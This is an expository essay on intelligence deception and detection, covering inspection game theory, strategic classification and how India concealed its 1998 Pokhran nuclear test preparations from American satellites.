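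Evidence from several channels can also show that a wrongly suspected source is genuine. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff wondered whether Britain's evidence for a German flying bomb, the V-1, was a hoax to divert effort from the Normandy landings. They sent the mathematician H. P. Robertson to examine all of Jones's evidence. According to Jones, Robertson was convinced within an hour that the threat was real. The bombs began to fall on London the following June.

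### When channels fail together

The view rests on multiplying probabilities. Suppose a deceiver has an 80 per cent chance of beating any one channel. If ten channels are independent, so that beating one makes it no easier to beat another, the chance of beating all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. But if the cover story that beats one channel also beats the rest, the chance stays near 0.8 and the other nine channels add almost no protection.

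Most real sets of channels lie somewhere between. A rough way to model this is to suppose that in a share *s* of cases the channels all stand or fall together, and that in the remaining cases they are independent. The deceiver's chance of beating *n* channels is then

*s* × 0.8 + (1 − *s*) × 0.8ⁿ

| Share of cases in which channels fail together | Chance of beating 10 channels | Chance of beating 20 channels |
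|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% | 41% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

However many channels the observer adds, the chance never falls below *s* × 0.8. If the channels have even a tenth of cases in common, that minimum is 8 per cent, and twenty channels bring the chance close to it. After that, finding out what the channels have in common is worth more than buying another one.

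The most dangerous weakness sensors can share is a cover story that fits what they all report. When Germany massed troops on the Soviet border in 1941, it passed the buildup off as an exercise. A perfect photograph, a perfect intercept and an honest spy could all have confirmed that the troops were there without contradicting that story. The observer can also create a shared weakness. Jones warned against telling a source too much about what the service already believes, because the source may unconsciously colour later reports to match, and those reports would then not be independent evidence.

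Independent sensors can also share a weakness if the same people judge all their reports. British chemical warfare experts at Porton dismissed reports that Germany had a nerve gas, probably because the materials were new to them. Reports from more agents would have gone to the same experts. Jones came to treat experts as another source, usually reliable but sometimes wrong, whose opinions an intelligence service should check against its other sources.

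Defenders of the view can reply that they asked for *independent* sensors, and that none of this shows that independence is impossible. An observer can choose sensors that fail for different reasons, such as a radar satellite, a record of cement purchases and a disaffected engineer. This works well against camouflage, but the observer needs sensors that can distinguish the innocent explanation from the guilty one to see through a cover story. For example, a military exercise should have an end date and use less live ammunition than an invasion. There may be only two or three such differences to look for, even if the observer has fifty sensors.

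### More sites than analysts

Each added channel also brings its own false alarms. Suppose an observer watches 10,000 innocent sites and one guilty site through ten independent channels. If each channel raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of the innocent sites, about 9.6 per cent of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 956 sites, will be flagged by at least one channel. If the guilty site's owner has an 80 per cent chance of beating each channel, at least one channel will flag that site 89 per cent of the time, but the observer will then have about 957 flagged sites to investigate.

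The observer can shorten the list by waiting until two or three channels agree, but it pays for this in missed detections.

| Channels that must raise an alarm | Innocent sites flagged, out of 10,000 | Chance of flagging the guilty site |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 956 | 89% |
| At least 2 | 43 | 62% |
| At least 3 | 1 | 32% |

An adversary who knows the threshold can do better still, by concentrating on enough channels to stay just under it.

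It is usually better to keep the low threshold and examine each flagged site more closely. If the closer examination wrongly confirms 1 per cent of innocent sites and catches the guilty one 90 per cent of the time, about ten innocent sites remain, and the guilty site is still among those left about 80 per cent of the time. This is Jones's advice to deepen channels as well as multiply them. It still requires 956 closer examinations, and the result depends on the second examination not sharing the weaknesses of the first.

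Jones had experienced the shortage of analysts himself. In 1943 commanders in the field wanted the codebreakers at Bletchley Park to work on messages of immediate use, and he had to press for them to spend some of their time on traffic about German missile trials. He later learned from that traffic that Germany had made at least 1,000 V-2 rockets by July 1944. The channel was already open, but it would have been useless if nobody had had time to read the messages. Staff who watch continuously also get tired, and Jones blamed this for Britain's failure to notice two German battleships leaving Brest in 1942. Hiring more people doesn't always help, because in an emergency each may assume that another has taken responsibility.

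Supporters of the many-sensors view now expect machines to sift the data. *AI and ISR*, a forum post whose title refers to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, argues that mobile launchers used to be safe partly because no human analyst could get through the sensor data before the launchers moved, and that machine learning is unusually good at separating a signal from noise. This is a fair reply to concerns about workload but a weaker one to concerns about error. Horowitz notes that there is no large record of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train an early-warning system on simulated ones, and that an enemy might also spoof it. If one program reads all ten channels, a blind spot in that program affects all ten.

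### Capability and intention

Most sensors measure objects, but the observer often wants to know about a decision. In 1995, American satellite photographs of India's test site could not show whether the prime minister had authorised a test, and more satellites would only have given Washington a sharper picture of the shafts.

Intercepts and human agents can report on decisions, so it is useful to have different kinds of channel, not just more channels. But few people know what a leader has decided, and a leader who suspects a leak can tell even fewer. Channels that reach those people are therefore scarce, and several may depend on the same adviser. An intention also becomes visible once acting on it requires steps that serve no other purpose, though by then there may be little time to respond.

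AI might also improve inferences about intentions. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks that better information about adversaries' capabilities and intentions would strengthen deterrence, provided that the algorithms are reliable and the data not too biased. This condition is hard to meet for intentions, because past decisions to start a war or test a bomb are few and differ greatly from one another. Sometimes the leader has not yet decided, so there is no intention to infer.

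The difficulty is smaller where the capability itself is forbidden, because inspectors who find a banned missile do not have to work out what its owner meant to do with it.

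## The view that a published method can be safe if it is built for adversaries

Cryptographers have assumed for more than a century that the enemy knows how their systems work. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs included among his requirements for a good military cipher that the system must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. This requirement is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Only the key, the short piece of information that sets the system for a particular day or correspondent, has to stay secret. An army can hardly hide a cipher that thousands of its soldiers use, and designing another takes a long time, but the army can change a key overnight.

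Game theorists who study inspections divide an observer's methods in a similar way. The observer publishes its rule, which covers the sites it may visit, how often it visits them, what counts as a violation and what happens to violators. It keeps secret the random draw that decides which sites it will visit each day. The adversary therefore knows the indicators and the response, but not where or when the observer will use its sensors. If a spy steals Tuesday's list, Tuesday's inspections are spoiled, but the observer can draw a new list for Wednesday.

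People outside the inspectorate may want proof that the draw is fair, and cryptography can provide it. Before the year begins, the observer publishes a code computed from its secret random numbers. The code doesn't reveal the numbers, but the observer cannot later produce different numbers that match it. The inspected parties then add random digits of their own, and a public formula turns both sets into a schedule. Neither side can steer the result. At the end of the year, the observer reveals its numbers, and anyone can check that it kept to the schedule.

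The comparison with ciphers has a weak point. A good cipher stays hard to break even for people who have studied its design for years, but somebody who reads a camera's specification may learn how to beat it. Publishing how often the observer looks is therefore much safer than publishing what its sensors can't see.

### How often an inspector has to look

The mathematics of inspection grew out of arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. He noted that the other side may tamper with the items to make a violation harder to find, so the problem included deception from the beginning. In *Inspection Games*, a survey of the field, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) treat inspection as ordinary statistical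 testing extended to situations with an opponent.

In the simplest version, a violator gains *g* if the inspector misses the violation and loses *b* if the inspector catches it. Obeying the rules pays 0. An inspection takes place with probability *p* and detects a violation with probability *d*, so the chance of detection is *pd*, and a violation pays on average

(1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *b*

Obeying is the better choice when this is negative, which happens when

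*pd* > *g* ÷ (*g* + *b*)

Suppose a violator gains 1 if undetected and loses 9 if caught. To deter the violation, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 per cent. If inspections never miss (*d* = 1), the inspector has to inspect just over 10 per cent of the time. If the violator's deceptions cut *d* to 0.3, the inspector has to inspect just over a third of the time. If they cut *d* to 0.1 or below, even constant inspection will not deter the violation.

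This answers the pessimism about known observers. With *d* at 0.3, the deceiver fools the inspector in seven inspections out of ten, but complying is still the better choice if inspections are frequent enough. The inspector can deter violations without knowing which of its clean reports were false, but it needs a fair estimate of *d*. An inspector that believes its sensors never miss might visit 15 per cent of the time and think it has a comfortable margin, but if *d* is really 0.3, the chance of detection is only 4.5 per cent and violating is the better choice.

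False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make obedience less attractive. If an inspection wrongly accuses an innocent party with probability *α*, and the accused suffers the same loss *b*, obeying no longer pays 0 but −*pαb*. Deterrence then requires

*p* × [*d* × (*g* + *b*) − *α* × *b*] > *g*

With *d* at 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the inspector has to visit about 48 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent.

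The simple game also treats a violation as a single event, although many violators gain more the longer they stay undetected. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) analyse a violator who gains a fixed amount per month and whom a thorough check at the end of the year will certainly expose. He obeys if his expected gain before detection is smaller than the penalty. Suppose the inspector can make one surprise visit, at the end of any of the first three quarters. Against a violator who chooses the best time to start, the best random schedule keeps the expected time to detection to five and a half months if the visit never misses a violation. If the visit misses half of them, the expected time rises only to eight months, because the year-end check remains reliable.

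### Why the inspector gains by announcing its plan

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, gave the inspector a selfish reason to publish its rule, apart from any legal requirement. He assumed that the inspector can choose to announce its probabilities in advance, and that the other side can't openly threaten to cheat because it has promised to obey.

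To see why this helps, suppose the inspector loses 1 for each inspection, 100 for an undetected violation, and 20 for a detected one, since even a detected violation means the agreement has failed. The other side's stakes are as before, and an inspection always detects a violation if there is one.

| Cost to the inspector | The other side obeys | The other side violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1 | 20 |
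| Don't inspect | 0 | 100 |

An inspector that is free to change its mind will skip a visit to save the cost if it expects obedience, and the other side, foreseeing this, will violate. In the only equilibrium, the inspector visits 10 per cent of the time and the other side violates about once in 81 opportunities, which is just often enough to make the visits worthwhile. The inspector's average cost is 1.23. If the inspector instead commits to visiting very slightly more than 10 per cent of the time, the other side does best by always obeying, and the average cost falls to about 0.10, roughly a twelfth of what it was.

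von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves the general result, and imagines the inspector using a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can verify. The inspector has to be unable to go back on its word, because an announcement alone leaves it with the old temptation to skip visits. After some years without a violation, somebody in charge of the budget will ask why the visits continue. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, carry the idea over to inspections that may raise false alarms. They find that obedience is still the other side's best strategy under reasonable assumptions.

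*Commitment versus Flexibility*, an economic analysis of law enforcement, examines the drawbacks of commitment. An authority can bind itself to a fixed plan of investigation, or decide how hard to investigate after seeing how bad the violations are. The choice matters most where catching the offender also repairs some of the harm, as with stolen property. An observer that has promised to spend all its effort on random visits may have nobody left to follow up a good tip. The obvious compromise is to commit to a minimum frequency of visits and hold some inspectors in reserve, but then both the adversary and the public can count on only the minimum.

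### What a violator learns by counting visits

Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits, and the inspected party can count them. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe Dresher's version of this problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler who learns of each inspection as it happens. Once the inspector has no visits left, the smuggler can act safely.

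Von Stengel's formula gives the size of this weakness. In an example with a year of twelve months, a single possible violation worth 1, a penalty of 9, and inspections that never miss, the inspector commits to the best random schedule for a given number of visits. The other side obeys while any visits remain and violates once they run out, so it never violates if the inspector still has a visit left for the last month.

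| Visits available in the year | Chance that a violation takes place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 1% |

An inspector with one visit should use it in the first month with a probability of only about 5 per cent, because deterrence comes from the unused visit.

The inspector does much better without a quota. If it makes an independent draw each month with an 11 per cent chance of a visit, it averages about 1.3 visits a year, and a site never gains by violating, because past visits don't help predict the next one. The drawback is an uneven workload, with four or more visits to the same site in roughly one year in thirty. An inspectorate with hundreds of sites can even out its total workload by visiting a fixed number each month and drawing the names afresh each time.

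In this model, the inspector's best schedule depends on how many months and visits remain, but not on how many violations it has already missed or what they were worth. An adversary therefore gains nothing by deceiving the inspector about past violations. This result assumes that the penalty rises in proportion to the gain from each violation, and few real penalties do.

### Publishing the test itself

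An inspector has to make a judgement at the end of a visit, and so far has simply had some chance of being right. Publishing the rule for that judgement is riskier, because people can change what the rule measures.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) models a game in which a designer publishes a test and people then alter their features to pass it, if passing is worth at least what the alteration costs. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 60. Approval is worth 10 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 1 to fake. If the lender sets the pass mark at 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more will pass. If it sets the pass mark at 70, only applicants with true scores of 60 or more will pass, because faking enough points would cost the others more than approval is worth. The published test then sorts everyone correctly, although qualified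 applicants with true scores below 70 have to spend money on faking the extra points.

This works because the designer knows how much effort faking takes, and it takes everyone the same effort. If dishonest applicants can fake points with half the effort, they can raise their scores by 20 points instead of 10, so a pass mark of 70 admits those whose true score is 50 or more. Hardt and colleagues find that a computer can quickly calculate a good test when the effort needed to fake follows a fairly simple pattern, but that the calculation can be intractable for arbitrary patterns. A state that regularly builds decoys is likely to find faking easier than other applicants do.

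Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, found that keeping a test's rule secret can make the test less accurate. In their model, people who can't see the rule guess it from the results of others. In the lending example, the lender sets the pass mark at 70 because it expects honest applicants to raise their scores to meet it. But an applicant with a true score of 65 who can't see the mark may wrongly guess that it is 65, do nothing, and fail. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the "price of opacity", and give conditions under which it is positive.

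Their result concerns a population that includes many people who deserve to pass. It is relevant to an observer that watches thousands of legitimate laboratories, because a laboratory that knows which purchases look suspicious can document them in advance and prevent a false alarm. It is weak evidence about a contest with a single determined adversary, where the observer wants the adversary to guess wrong. The observer has to weigh the false alarms that publication would prevent against the violations it would assist.

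In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2022) conclude that, to limit the damage from manipulation, a decision-maker should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than would seem right once the data are in. People put more effort into manipulating a measure when it is given more weight, and because some are better at this than others, manipulation adds noise.

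A small version of their model shows how much this can matter. The decision-maker estimates the true quantity for each person by multiplying that person's reported score by a weight. The score equals the true quantity plus manipulation, and manipulation equals the weight multiplied by the person's skill at gaming. The true quantity and skill each have a variance of 1 across people.

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
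|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 |
| 1 (take it at face value) | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (adjust for manipulation without commitment) | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (commit in advance to the best weight) | 0.29 |

Taking the score at face value is no better than ignoring it. Most of the improvement comes from expecting manipulation, and committing to a weight in advance adds a little more. The commitment has to be real, because if people believe the weight will be 0.59, they manipulate less, the scores become more reliable, and the decision-maker would then want to raise the weight to about 0.74. People who foresee that increase will not reduce their manipulation.

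An observer of weapons sites should rely less on indicators that are cheap to fake, such as radio chatter, and more on those that are expensive to fake, such as the amount of earth moved. The observer can say so publicly, because knowing which indicators count doesn't make the expensive ones any cheaper to fake.

### Probing a secret profile

Adversaries can also learn what they need to know about a test that nobody has published. In 2002 American airports used a computer system that compared passengers with a secret profile and marked some of them for a closer search. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that a terrorist group could defeat the system without learning anything about the profile. The group would send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, and they would know from whether they were searched if the system had marked them. Anyone searched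 would drop out, and those who passed several times in a row would carry out the attack.

Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that the profile made flying less safe than the same effort spent on random searches. Whether this is right depends on the size of the attacking group. Suppose an airport can search 10 per cent of passengers. If it chooses them all at random, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of being searched. Now suppose it chooses only 2 per cent at random and uses the remaining searches on passengers marked by a profile, which marks each would-be attacker with a probability of 60 per cent, independently. A lone attacker who makes no test flights then has a 61 per cent chance of being searched, so the profile is far better. But a group of five will usually include someone the profile doesn't mark, and that member has only about a 2 per cent chance of being searched. If a group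 whose members are all marked counts as stopped, the airport stops a group of five about 10 per cent of the time, the same as with random searches alone, and a group of ten about 3 per cent of the time.

The calculation favors the attackers in some ways. Test flights cost money and expose the group to other kinds of detection, and the profile may change between the test and the attack. If the profile flags people for something they share, such as how they bought their tickets, the whole group may pass or fail together. But the argument applies to any fixed profile that reacts visibly, at airports or elsewhere. Probing doesn't help against random selection, because passing today doesn't make someone more likely to pass tomorrow.

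An observer can keep the benefits of a profile by hiding its reactions, for instance by examining a suspicious shipment's paperwork without stopping the shipment. Reactions are harder to hide when the observer has to intervene. The observer can also raise the share of random searches until even the safest-looking person faces enough risk to be deterred, and use the profile only for the remaining searches.

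### Detectors that expect evasion

A designer can build a detector on the assumption that somebody is faking the features it measures, instead of avoiding features that can be faked. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, compare two such designs. They start from a standard statistical detector, which accepts a fixed rate of false alarms and catches as many violators as it can within that limit. An attacker who knows exactly how the detector works intercepts the user's messages to it and alters them. The attacker's penalty grows the further the altered messages depart from the originals.

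The passive detector in their model treats each message as genuine. Its detection rate falls exponentially as the distortion grows, and falls to zero if distortion carries no penalty. The proactive detector uses a decision rule that accounts for what an intelligent attacker would have done to the messages. It does better than the passive detector, recovering some of the performance lost to the attacker's knowledge, but worse than an ordinary detector would with no attacker present.

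The proactive detector succeeds partly because it is given the attacker's aims and the penalty he incurs for distortion, much as the receiver was in Zhang and Zhu's earlier game. Hu and colleagues support their analysis with a case study of intrusion detection in computer networks. This setting is favourable because a network's defender sees a huge number of messages and can learn what normal ones look like. An observer of secret weapons programmes has few past cases to learn from.

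Better detectors may also help the deceiver. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, studied honeypots, decoy computers that a network's defender (the deceiver) sets up to attract and study intruders (the observers). In their model, the defender can sometimes gain when the intruder learns to detect deception. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, reached the same result in a fuller model, but from numerical examples rather than a general proof.

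Their equations suggest why this happens. Suppose 70 per cent of the computers are real and 30 per cent are honeypots, and the intruder cares equally about both kinds of mistake. With no way of checking, he ignores what the machines appear to be and attacks them all. He is right 70 per cent of the time, and disguising the real machines protects none of them. Now suppose he has a detector that catches 90 per cent of disguises and raises false alarms on 30 per cent of undisguised machines. He starts to take appearances into account, because they are now informative, and in equilibrium he is right 75 per cent of the time. But he now leaves a quarter of the real machines alone, so the defender also gains if he values those much more than the chance to study an intruder.

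An observer who ignores a channel can't be deceived through it, but loses that protection once a detector is good enough to make the channel worth using. Even so, in the numerical results of Pawlick and colleagues, the receiver never loses by having a better detector. They also prove that, when both kinds of error matter equally to the receiver, senders tell the truth more often if the detector accepts more false alarms to catch more lies. Detectors tuned to avoid false alarms have the opposite effect. The receiver seems to do best when it balances the two errors, so the setting that produces the most honesty may not be the best one for the receiver.

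### Adversaries who do not mind detection

All the reasoning about deterrence assumes a violator who would rather not be caught. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, pointed out that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. The possible consequences he listed were the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. An inspectorate controls none of these. It can publish *p* and work on *d*, but *b* depends on what governments are willing to do after receiving its report.

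Outsiders rarely know *g* and *b* precisely either. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that in many applications people can estimate them only very roughly or not at all. Only their ratio matters, which helps, but the ratio differs between violators. The statistician Carl Bennett said that administrators of the international nuclear inspectorate were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem" when they wanted to set a single detection probability for states with different incentives.

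Random inspections, however frequent, cannot deter some violators. If the gain is 99 times the loss, the chance of detection has to exceed 99 per cent. If the violator expects to die in the attempt and doesn't care, *b* is close to zero and only certain detection would deter him. An inspector then has to stop the act itself, and random inspections designed for deterrence are bad at this. In the earlier example, an 11 per cent schedule is enough to deter a cautious violator, but an undeterrable one gets past it 89 per cent of the time. Anyone guarding against catastrophic acts would have to expect some adversaries of this kind.

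A heavier penalty can make up for a weak sensor. If inspections detect only 5 per cent of violations and raise no false alarms, a penalty of more than 19 times the gain still deters, provided that the inspector is always there. But if the adversary matches the data perfectly, so that the sensor raises an alarm equally often whether or not there is a violation, *d* equals *α*. The condition for deterrence with false alarms then reduces to *pα* > 1, which no probabilities can satisfy. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it falls on the innocent as often as on the guilty.

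The observer must also be able to choose at random where or when to look. An inspector can pick a site on the morning of the visit, but a satellite follows an orbit that others can calculate. Unless it can manoeuvre, or there are enough other satellites to leave no gaps in coverage, an adversary can predict when it won't be watching, even if its owner publishes nothing.

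## How India hid its 1998 test preparations from satellites

Writers often cite India's nuclear tests of May 1998 as a case of evading satellites by knowing when they would pass overhead. India could work out those times, and since the American protest of 1995 it had also known some of the signs that analysts looked for. Writers disagree about whether this knowledge was enough to deceive the United States, because American agencies were also not paying India much attention.

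### From the protest to the tests

The preparations of late 1995 were hard to interpret, even for analysts who were watching closely. The declassified papers that Burr edited include e-mails from the period, one titled "The Mystery of the Cables Continues". Engineers run such cables down a test shaft to measure the explosion. Over several days the cables seemed to change shape, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from a new angle. At another drill site, analysts saw many trucks and people, and a dish that might have been for television or encrypted messages.

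Clark writes that when Ambassador Wisner protested, the Indians asked why the United States expected a test. Wisner answered by showing them imagery of vehicles and test equipment moving around the site. The imagery made the accusation harder to deny, but it also revealed more than an accusation alone would have.

Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a leader of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), was prime minister for 13 days in 1996. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's chronology *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), he authorised a test but called it off after the devices had been placed in their shafts. That August, out of office, he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" He returned to power in March 1998 on a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons".

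Preparations began on 20 March, before Vajpayee had committed to a test. On 9 April he asked how long the scientists needed, and they said thirty days. India's president, whom nobody had told about the plan, would be abroad until 10 May, and a test during his tour would have embarrassed him. Testing before the president left also posed a problem, because the daughter of Rajagopala Chidambaram, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, was getting married on 27 April, and people would have become suspicious if Chidambaram had missed the wedding. The scientists settled on 11 May.

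Engineers lowered the first three devices into their shafts on 10 May and sealed the last shaft at 7.30 the next morning, 90 minutes before the planned firing. The firing was then delayed until about 3.45 p.m., which was 6.15 a.m. in Washington. Two smaller tests followed on 13 May.

American satellites had photographed some of the preparations. Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), which relays *Washington Post* reporting, mentions bulldozers near the site on 8 May. The *Independent* reported that "clear-cut" evidence of a test reached Washington around midnight on 10 May, about six hours before the explosion. Shortly after three o'clock, an analyst saw a picture of fences coming down, but experienced officers took nearly five more hours to arrive and review it.

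By then senior officials were hearing the news from CNN. In *The Lost Half Century* (Brookings, 2004), the opening chapter of his memoir, Strobe Talbott, deputy secretary of state at the time, describes telephoning the deputy director of central intelligence for details. The deputy director knew nothing about it, and joked that hearing it first from another department was even worse than hearing it from television.

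### Measures against each channel

The army's 58 Engineer Regiment took most of the measures against cameras, and these measures closely match the signs of test preparations seen in 1995. The soldiers did much of the work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking places by dawn, so that anyone comparing daytime photographs would conclude that nothing had moved. They buried the cables and replaced the desert vegetation on top. They shaped heaps of sand like wind-blown dunes and hung camouflage nets over shafts. The nets may have been a mistake, because a new net over a shaft that had been uncovered for almost two decades could attract attention.

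The regiment also had to look idle. Chand (2020), an army signals officer who helped to arrange communications for the tests, recalls in *SHAKTI 98* that the regiment kept up its usual drills, cricket matches and bingo. He writes that doing this on top of the secret work kept it busy round the clock for almost two months. He also recalls that the visiting scientists wore combat dress but kept their sports shoes because they couldn't get used to army boots.

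Earth-moving is normally hard to conceal, but India had finished most of it at Pokhran long before the 1998 tests, so it had less to hide than a country starting afresh. Suman writes in *Two 600 feet deep shafts, dug in 1981-82 by 113 Engineer Regiment* that the army had sunk the two main shafts some sixteen years earlier and that various regiments had maintained them ever since. This maintenance gave soldiers and vehicles an innocent reason to visit the shafts. The smaller tests used dry wells that villagers had abandoned, according to Force, an Indian defence magazine.

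India used code words on the range's radio links to guard against eavesdroppers. One shaft was called "White House" or "whisky", and another "Taj Mahal". Chand received his orders on 9 May, two days before the test. He had to connect six points to a control centre by secure radio, using as few people as possible and no officers. The general commanding the army corps did not know the timing until that week.

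India used older, simpler measures against spies. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, pretending to attend a conference elsewhere, and then went secretly to Pokhran. Clark writes that even senior cabinet ministers did not know of the decision to test. American intelligence had little chance of finding someone who did, because the CIA had recruited no spies with information on India's nuclear intentions. Its deputy station chief in New Delhi had also been forced to leave the country recently, after a botched attempt to recruit a senior Indian counter-intelligence officer.

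Most of this was concealment, and the deception came mainly through diplomats. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) describes Indian leaders assuring two senior American officials that they were conducting a full review of security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty. The Associated Press reported that the State Department later counted 20 high-level contacts in which Indians had denied any immediate plan to test. Because so few people knew the truth, some of the officials who gave these assurances probably believed them, which likely made them more convincing.

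These measures did not hide what Indian politicians said in public. Anyone could read the manifesto, and on 2 April Pakistan's prime minister wrote to President Clinton that India was taking "a giant step" towards an operational nuclear force. On 13 April, four days after Vajpayee had asked for a date, the CIA produced a paper on the new government. According to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006), the paper hardly discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent.

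### Why the satellites' timetable was no secret

Accounts from the time differ on how many satellites could photograph Pokhran. The Associated Press counted two optical and two radar satellites. Jonkers (1998), in *AFIO Intelligence Notes Issue 24*, a newsletter for former intelligence officers, counted three optical and two radar satellites, and said they probably passed over the site no more than two or three times a day.

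These satellites circle the Earth in about 98 minutes. The plane of the orbit keeps almost the same direction in space while the Earth turns beneath it, so each circuit crosses the equator about 25 degrees of longitude west of the one before. On most circuits, the satellite passes too far from any given site to see it. Its motion depends almost entirely on gravity, with a little drag from the upper atmosphere, so anyone with a few numbers describing today's orbit can predict its position for days ahead. The owner can't keep those numbers secret, because the satellite reflects sunlight and people on the ground can time it as it passes the stars. Hobbyists had tracked American spy satellites for decades with little more than stopwatches and binoculars.

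Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, calculated the satellite passes over Pokhran a week after the first test, using orbital data from public websites. The data dated from five to twelve days before the test, so India could have made the same forecast in advance. He found that five satellites came into view of the site between 13 and 15 times a day. This is closer to Jonkers's estimate than it seems, because on many of those passes the satellite stayed low in the sky, where it could see the ground only from a distance and at a slant. Between two and five passes a day climbed higher than 60 degrees, and a satellite does not always photograph a site it can see.

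The satellite passes came in two groups, one from mid-morning to early afternoon and a longer one from early evening into the night. Most days had two gaps of at least three hours, and some gaps lasted seven. Each pass lasted 7 to 18 minutes. If India had stopped work for every pass, it would have lost only about three hours a day.

More than half the passes fell in the evening or at night, and two or three of those were by radar satellites, which don't need light. The optical satellites could also detect heat. Darkness therefore protected the soldiers well only against ordinary photography. To avoid the other sensors, they had to stop work when a satellite came over, and American officials came to believe they had.

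Thomson noticed that the explosion on 11 May fell near the middle of a gap. This is weak evidence of careful timing, because the long gaps took up ten to thirteen hours of each day, so a test at a random hour would have had nearly an even chance of falling in one. The hour of the explosion hardly mattered, since seismic stations were bound to detect it.

India originally planned to test at nine in the morning. That was before the day's first daytime satellite pass, which Thomson's table puts at 9.55 Indian time, or 12.25 a.m. in Washington. The delay exposed the site to that pass and five more. The "clear-cut" evidence reportedly arrived close to the time of the first pass. If these times are right, the Americans may have got their best picture because the test was delayed.

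CIA Director George Tenet told lawmakers that India had deliberately chosen a season of sandstorms, which block the view of optical satellites and erase tyre tracks. The storms may well have helped, but the known reasons for the date were the thirty days the scientists needed to prepare, a presidential tour and a wedding.

A satellite's owner can make the timetable wrong by changing the orbit. But The Week's *POKHRAN2@20* (1998) quotes U. R. Rao, a member of India's Space Commission, who pointed out that constant manoeuvres shorten a satellite's life. Thomson also wondered whether satellites that the hobbyists had lost track of might have been filling some of the gaps. Rao thought the fundamental precaution was to keep activity at the site to a minimum, which works even against satellites missing from the timetable.

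### An example with sixty photographs

Suppose visible work goes on for 8 hours a day, and satellites photograph the site three times a day for 20 days. If the workers know when the satellites pass over, they can stop for each photograph, and none of the 60 will show them at work.

Now suppose the photographs come at random times. Each has a one-in-three chance of showing the work, so about 20 of the 60 should do so. The chance that none does is (2/3)⁶⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion. But an analyst also has to recognise the work as preparation for a test. If that happens with a share *r* of the photographs that show work, the chance of getting no warning is

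(1 − *r*/3)⁶⁰

The table also gives the result for a site whose workers know about every satellite except one, which takes a single photograph a day at a random time.

| Share of revealing photographs that analysts recognise | No warning from 60 random photographs | No warning from 20 random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All | Almost 0% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 5 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 1 in 20 | 36% | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 94% |

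If analysts recognise everything, a single unknown satellite can defeat the best timetable. If they recognise only one revealing photograph in twenty, there is still more than a one-in-three chance that 60 random photographs will give no warning. This is why India had to hide the indicators as well as time the work. Timing also can't hide traces that remain after the work stops. Soldiers can take cover for a quarter of an hour, but a trench or a heap of fresh sand will still be there when the satellite arrives.

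The share *r* depends on both sides. India lowered it by burying cables and parking bulldozers in their usual places, and the United States lowered it by leaving photographs unread. We can't tell from the surprise alone which side lowered it more.

### Dividing the blame

Early explanations in Washington attributed the surprise mostly to Indian skill. Gertz (1998), in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, quoted one official as claiming "zero warning" and another as saying that the satellites "saw and heard nothing". Later reports about 8 and 11 May contradict the second claim.

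Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report remains secret, but he discussed it at a press conference on 2 June. He told a reporter that the surprise was "about equal" parts American failure and Indian success.

Jeremiah's team had ten analysts spend about five days going through the old material, and they began to find signs that something might have been going on. Before the tests, only one analyst had been regularly assigned to the task. So India hadn't hidden everything, though the ten analysts had the advantage of knowing what had happened and when. Jeremiah also said that much of the activity before the test resembled what had gone on at Pokhran for years, including the preparations of 1995 and 1996. Preparing tests and calling them off may have unintentionally given India much of the benefit of staging harmless look-alikes.

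He put more emphasis on American officials' assumptions. They expected the BJP, like many Western politicians, to drop an expensive manifesto promise once in office. They also could not see why India would give up trade and aid for a test. Burr notes that scientists at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory had rated India's ability to build a weapon rather low, which added a technical reason for doubt.

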